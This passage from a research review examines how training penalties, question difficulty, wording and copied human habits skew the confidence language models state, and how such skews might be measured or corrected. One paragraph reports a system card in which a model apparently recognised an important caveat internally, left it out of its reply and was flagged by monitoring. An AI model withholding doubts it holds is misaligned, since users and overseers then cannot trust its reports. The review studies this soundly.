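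Evidence on how policy affects grading is also missing. Developers publish general principles for their models' behaviour but seldom publish the detailed instructions graders follow or the weight given to each kind of error. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many needless warnings a developer would accept to avoid one missed illness.

In experiments on parts of the step from grading to reward, raters tended to reject hedged replies, and the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly. A legal department that wanted more cautious replies would have to overcome this preference for directness. None of the experiments tested whether an instruction to warn users about danger would overcome it.

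The evidence is strongest for the last step, in which the reward affects the probability a model reports. Leng and colleagues changed a language model's stated confidence by retraining a reward model, and Tan and colleagues produced a much larger change by scoring stated confidence directly. But both experiments measured models' confidence in their own answers, and neither multiplied the penalty for missing a dangerous outcome. The closest evidence on that penalty comes from the hospital prediction models discussed earlier, which were not language models. They overstated the risk of a disease after their developers gave rare cases extra weight.

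Other studies examine only the answers users see. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that language models included a disclaimer in 26.3% of their answers to medical questions in 2022, but in only 0.97% in 2025. For models interpreting medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. These declines are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of lawsuits makes chatbots steadily more cautious. However, a disclaimer is a standard sentence, so a model can drop it without changing the risk it would state.

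Studies of triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, have found errors in both directions. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations in the Emergency Department* (Williams et al., 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were too ready to recommend admission, scans and antibiotics. But *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's health service recommended care that was not urgent enough in about half of the test emergencies.

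Neither result shows that the model's probabilities are skewed, because a triage recommendation depends on a threshold as well as a risk estimate. A model that accurately estimates a 5% chance of a heart attack should still send the patient to hospital, since missing a heart attack is much worse than making an unnecessary trip. A model that sends too many people may be overstating the risk, or it may be applying too low a threshold to an accurate estimate. To tell which, researchers would need the model's stated probabilities of illness and how often patients given each probability turned out to be ill. No published study appears to have compared those figures before and after a change in a developer's legal liability.

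## Separating a penalty's effect from other causes, and correcting it

A model can overstate its confidence, or a patient's risk of a heart attack, for reasons other than a training penalty. Hard questions, a change of subject, habits copied from human writing and the wording of a request can all change the confidence a model states. Some of these effects are larger than the differences Tan and colleagues found between lenient and harsh scoring rules, so researchers have to rule them out before attributing a skew to a penalty.

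### Hard questions and easy ones

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have studied it since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues looked for it in eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 in a preregistered study.

Hard and easy questions usually differ in subject too, so the LifeEval test keeps the subject the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for every guess.

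The averages given earlier for the hardest questions, 34.2% confidence and a true chance of 9.6%, are for a margin of one year. With a margin of twenty years, the models averaged 80.5% confidence when the true chance was 92.0%. The true chance rose by 82 points and stated confidence by 46. Confidence that moves about half as far as the true chance will be too high when that chance is low and too low when it is high, even if no reward favoured either error.

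The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes too little when accuracy changes. The models in this test could see the margin in the prompt, so they had the information to tell hard questions from easy ones.

The effect was much weaker in models sold as reasoning models. For every ten points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by 1.7 points in these models and by 7.3 in the chat models. Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. More than 70% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 showed strong signs of memorisation. But two Claude Sonnet models showed almost none, and their overconfidence grew by only 1.8 and 3.3 points.

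A penalty ratio multiplies the odds in the same direction on every question, so it can't by itself cause the hard-easy effect, in which a model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. But on a test with only hard questions, the hard-easy effect looks just like the result of punishing hedges.

Misleading questions also make a penalty's effect harder to isolate. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and had them rate each task's difficulty. The models recognised the hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring hurt their performance most on problems they had rated easy. A test with many red herrings would probably make a model look more overconfident even if its training hadn't changed.

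### Subject, copied habits and wording

Bias can also change with the task when accuracy stays about the same. Michael and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on LifeEval and on HaluEval, in which the model reads a ready-made answer and gives the probability that it is correct. The model scored 54.0% on LifeEval, and 52.1% of the HaluEval answers were correct. Its average confidence was 49.8% on LifeEval and 95.7% on HaluEval, so the same model, with the same training, was about 4 points underconfident on one and 44 points overconfident on the other.

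Models also pick up human ways of expressing doubt, such as rounding. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people round numbers when they don't need precision or don't know the exact value. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' confidences were multiples of five, as were 61% of the reasoning models'. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a reported confidence by at most 2.5 percentage points, so it can't explain a large bias.

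Another human habit could matter more for reports of risk. Listeners take "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two are equally common, and speakers hedge more when the consequences are serious. A model that copied these habits from human text might overstate serious risks even if its own training didn't penalise missing them, since the asymmetric penalty would have fallen on the people who wrote the text. This is a conjecture, because the evidence is about people.

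The wording of a request can change a model's stated confidence even when the answer is fixed. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models for their confidence in the same trivia answers, using equivalent prompts with different wording. Stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. The average ignores the direction of these changes, so they may partly cancel over many questions. Other wording shifts confidence in one direction. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompts with cues about attitude raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the models' internal confidence.

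In Tan and colleagues' runs, replacing RLCR's symmetric score with the rule that penalized overconfidence most heavily shifted Qwen2.5's average bias by only one or two points. Changing the prompt between two tests could hide an effect of that size or create a false one.

### The comparison that isolates a penalty

To show that a penalty causes a skew, researchers need to train copies of one starting model on the same questions, with the same algorithm and number of steps, and change only the penalty. Every copy should state its confidence throughout training and be asked for it in the same way during the test. Difficulty, subject, wording and copied habits then affect every copy alike, so they don't contribute to the differences between copies. Tan and colleagues' comparison of eight rewards and Bereket and Leskovec's comparison of GRPO with and without the division both follow this plan.

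Researchers should report the signed bias separately for easy and hard questions. They should sort the questions by difficulty before training, for example by the starting model's success rate. If they sorted by the trained model's own results, every question it got wrong would show overconfidence, whatever confidence it had stated. They should also report average confidence, because a rise in accuracy shrinks overconfidence even if confidence stays the same.

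Multiplying a penalty by five makes the total penalty larger as well as lopsided, and a larger penalty may train the model faster, which confounds the comparison. Training two copies of the model with opposite asymmetries gets around this. One copy has its Brier penalty multiplied by five when its answer is right, and the other when its answer is wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the reports that minimize the expected penalty are 92% for the first copy and 32% for the second. Anything else that inflates confidence should raise both numbers, but the asymmetric penalty should drive them apart. In log odds, the predicted gap between the copies is 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2, on every question.

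None of the language-model experiments described so far includes such a pair, so it is unknown how much of the predicted gap would appear.

### What a model estimates and what it writes

A penalty might change only the number a model writes, or it might also change the information the number is based on. If it changes only the number, a correction can recover a good probability.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) looked for that information in a model that forecasts events, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes gave well-calibrated probabilities, while the model's written forecasts were overconfident. The signal was already present at the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. The paper concludes that the overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". That conclusion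 may be too strong, because researchers usually fit probes to known outcomes, and the fitting itself moves the average probability toward the rate at which the events occurred. The result shows that the activations contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the model forms a calibrated probability and then misstates it.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes a similar view of small models. It cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the signals for correctness and stated confidence lie at right angles in a model's activations, so one can change without the other.

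Post-training seems to widen the gap between a model's stated and internal confidence. Across 30 models, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found only a weak link between the two on individual questions. Instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence, with larger gaps and worse calibration. But instruction tuning changes many things at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty.

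A frontier model has also shown signs of unreported doubt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes replies in which the model appeared to represent a caveat as important and then left it out. The evidence comes from a tool that translates internal activations into sentences. Anthropic chose these transcripts because its monitoring had flagged them as concerning, and most came from an early version, so they don't show how common the omission is.

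Training can close the gap between a model's stated confidence and the agreement among its samples. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models attach a confidence to each sentence. They rewarded the models when that confidence matched how consistently repeated samples supported the sentence. The reward also covered correctness, factual calibration and format. They used GRPO without the division.

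Their addition, called metacognitive feedback, asks the model to predict what share of its confidences will match. When a reply matches better than the group's average, the algorithm multiplies that part of its training signal by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A good match thus counts up to twice as much if the model also predicted it. The runs with and without this factor are otherwise identical, so comparing them isolates its effect. The match score below ranges from 0 to 1, and the figures are averages over ten question sets.

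| Model | Training | Match score | Accuracy | Brier penalty of sampled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | reward only | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | reward and feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | reward only | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | reward and feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

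All the models trained on PopQA alone, and the feedback made the biggest difference on tasks they hadn't trained on. Adding the feedback raised Qwen's match score from 0.75 to 0.85 on PopQA and from 0.20 to 0.82 on HaluEval.

Training changed the written numbers, and the last column shows that it also made agreement among the samples a better guide to whether an answer was right. The two improvements don't always occur together. With the feedback, Llama's stated confidence matched its samples more closely than without it, but the samples were less reliable. In another run, with randomly chosen training questions, Qwen reached a match score of 0.76 and a Brier penalty of 0.18 while its accuracy fell to 23%.

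Sampled agreement is therefore an unreliable standard for what a model "really" estimates, since training changes it too. It can also perform worse than stated confidence. In Meyer and colleagues' test, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among three further samples. All the samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

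A probe fitted before training and applied again afterwards would be a steadier reference. Bottman and Oblomkov did this with their collapsed models and found the distinction between the two kinds of problem largely intact. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* leaves open whether training on a calibration reward sharpens or degrades such a signal.

### Dividing out a known ratio

If a penalty ratio w has multiplied the odds, dividing the reported odds by w restores the honest probability. With w = 5, a report of 56% means odds of about 5 to 4. Dividing those odds by 5 gives 1 to 4, or 20%.

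Dividing the reported odds by five, the factor implied by the reward code, corrects the report only if training brought the model to the report that earns the most reward. If training moved the model only halfway there in log odds, the model multiplies the odds by √5, about 2.2, and reports a 20% chance as 36%. Dividing those odds by five turns the 36% into 10%, which is too low.

Rounding also loses information that division can't recover. If the model reports to the nearest 5%, then with w = 5 a report of 100% could mean any honest probability from about 89% up.

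### Recalibrating from results

When the ratio is unknown, a developer can estimate a correction from questions with known answers. Temperature scaling, which largely fixed the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model, divides every log odds by one number, T. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75%, 10% becomes 25% and 50% stays the same. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on those questions.

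Fitted recalibration adds a shift:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Here b is the inverse temperature, 1/T, and a shifts every report in the same direction. If only a penalty ratio of 5 skews a forecaster's reports, enough data will give b = 1 and a = −ln 5.

Temperature scaling alone can't remove this skew:

| True chance | Report with w = 5 | After temperature scaling, T = 2 | After dividing the odds by 5 |
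|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 53% | 20% |
| 50% | 83% | 69% | 50% |
| 80% | 95% | 82% | 80% |

The temperature seems to have worked where the true chance is 80%, but it has hardly helped where the true chance is 20%. A higher temperature would not do much better, because dividing log odds by a positive number never moves a probability across 50%. A developer who checked only the high forecasts would conclude that the problem had been overconfidence and that the correction had fixed it.

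Both methods fail when the reports have collapsed to one value, and some models come close to this. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

Suppose a model states 99% for each of 1,000 answers and 600 are right. A temperature of 11.3 turns every 99% into 60%. In fitted recalibration, infinitely many combinations of a and b fit the data, and all of them also give 60%. The calibration bias and ECE are now zero, but AUROC is still 0.5. An answer with a 95% chance of being right and one with a 25% chance both get 60%, because the model stated 99% for both. If the model is right 80% of the time on the next set of questions, the corrected probabilities will be 20 percentage points too low.

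Any repair then has to use something other than the written number, such as samples or activations, or retrain the model. Retraining isn't certain to work either. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how much its samples agreed. The preregistered attempt failed, and only a version devised afterwards did better.

Even when the reports vary, a correction fitted to one subject can make calibration worse in another. On Michael and colleagues' law-school logic questions, GPT-4o averaged 86% confidence and 36% accuracy. Subtracting 2.35 from the log odds of its confidence would bring the average close to its accuracy. On SAT reading questions, where it averaged 79% confidence and 93% accuracy, the same shift would lower its average confidence to about 27%.

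### How well calibrated the newest models are

There is little published evidence on the calibration of late-2026 models, and it is mixed. Fable 5 was underconfident on Sánchez's chart-reading items and got nearly all of them right, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was very overconfident about the geometry conjectures in Khaitan and colleagues' test and solved few of them. The hard-easy effect could explain both results, but difficulty can't explain everything, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident on the same chart-reading items.

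Model developers' own reports often don't compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies. The honesty section of Anthropic's September card instead gives a result on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57. A model could get that score with 21.5% wrong answers and no abstentions, or with 6.5% wrong answers and 30% abstentions, so readers can't tell from it how often Mythos 5.1 bluffs.

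The comparison with the previous model is more informative. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, but its net score was nearly the same. If nothing else changed, only about half of the additional answers were right.

*Behold Mythos!* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports independent results for an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, which ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined. Rewarding accuracy alone would encourage this pattern, but we can't tell from the rankings whether such a reward caused it.

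The November system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), calls the newest model, Mythos 5.2, "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because, in an exercise with expert biologists, it overestimated how new minor variations on existing work were. This judgement covers the model's opinions in one field and involves no stated probabilities. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 had match scores of only 0.70 and 0.61, even with prompts designed to help them express uncertainty.

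The two cards contain little information about penalties. In describing how it trained Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions post-training aimed at the values in its published constitution and workers who choose between replies. It doesn't mention a penalty for wrong answers, credit for abstaining or a score for stated confidence. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the training summary for version 5.2. Outsiders can therefore see that Mythos 5.1 answers more questions than Mythos 5 did, but they can't tell whether a change in the reward caused this.
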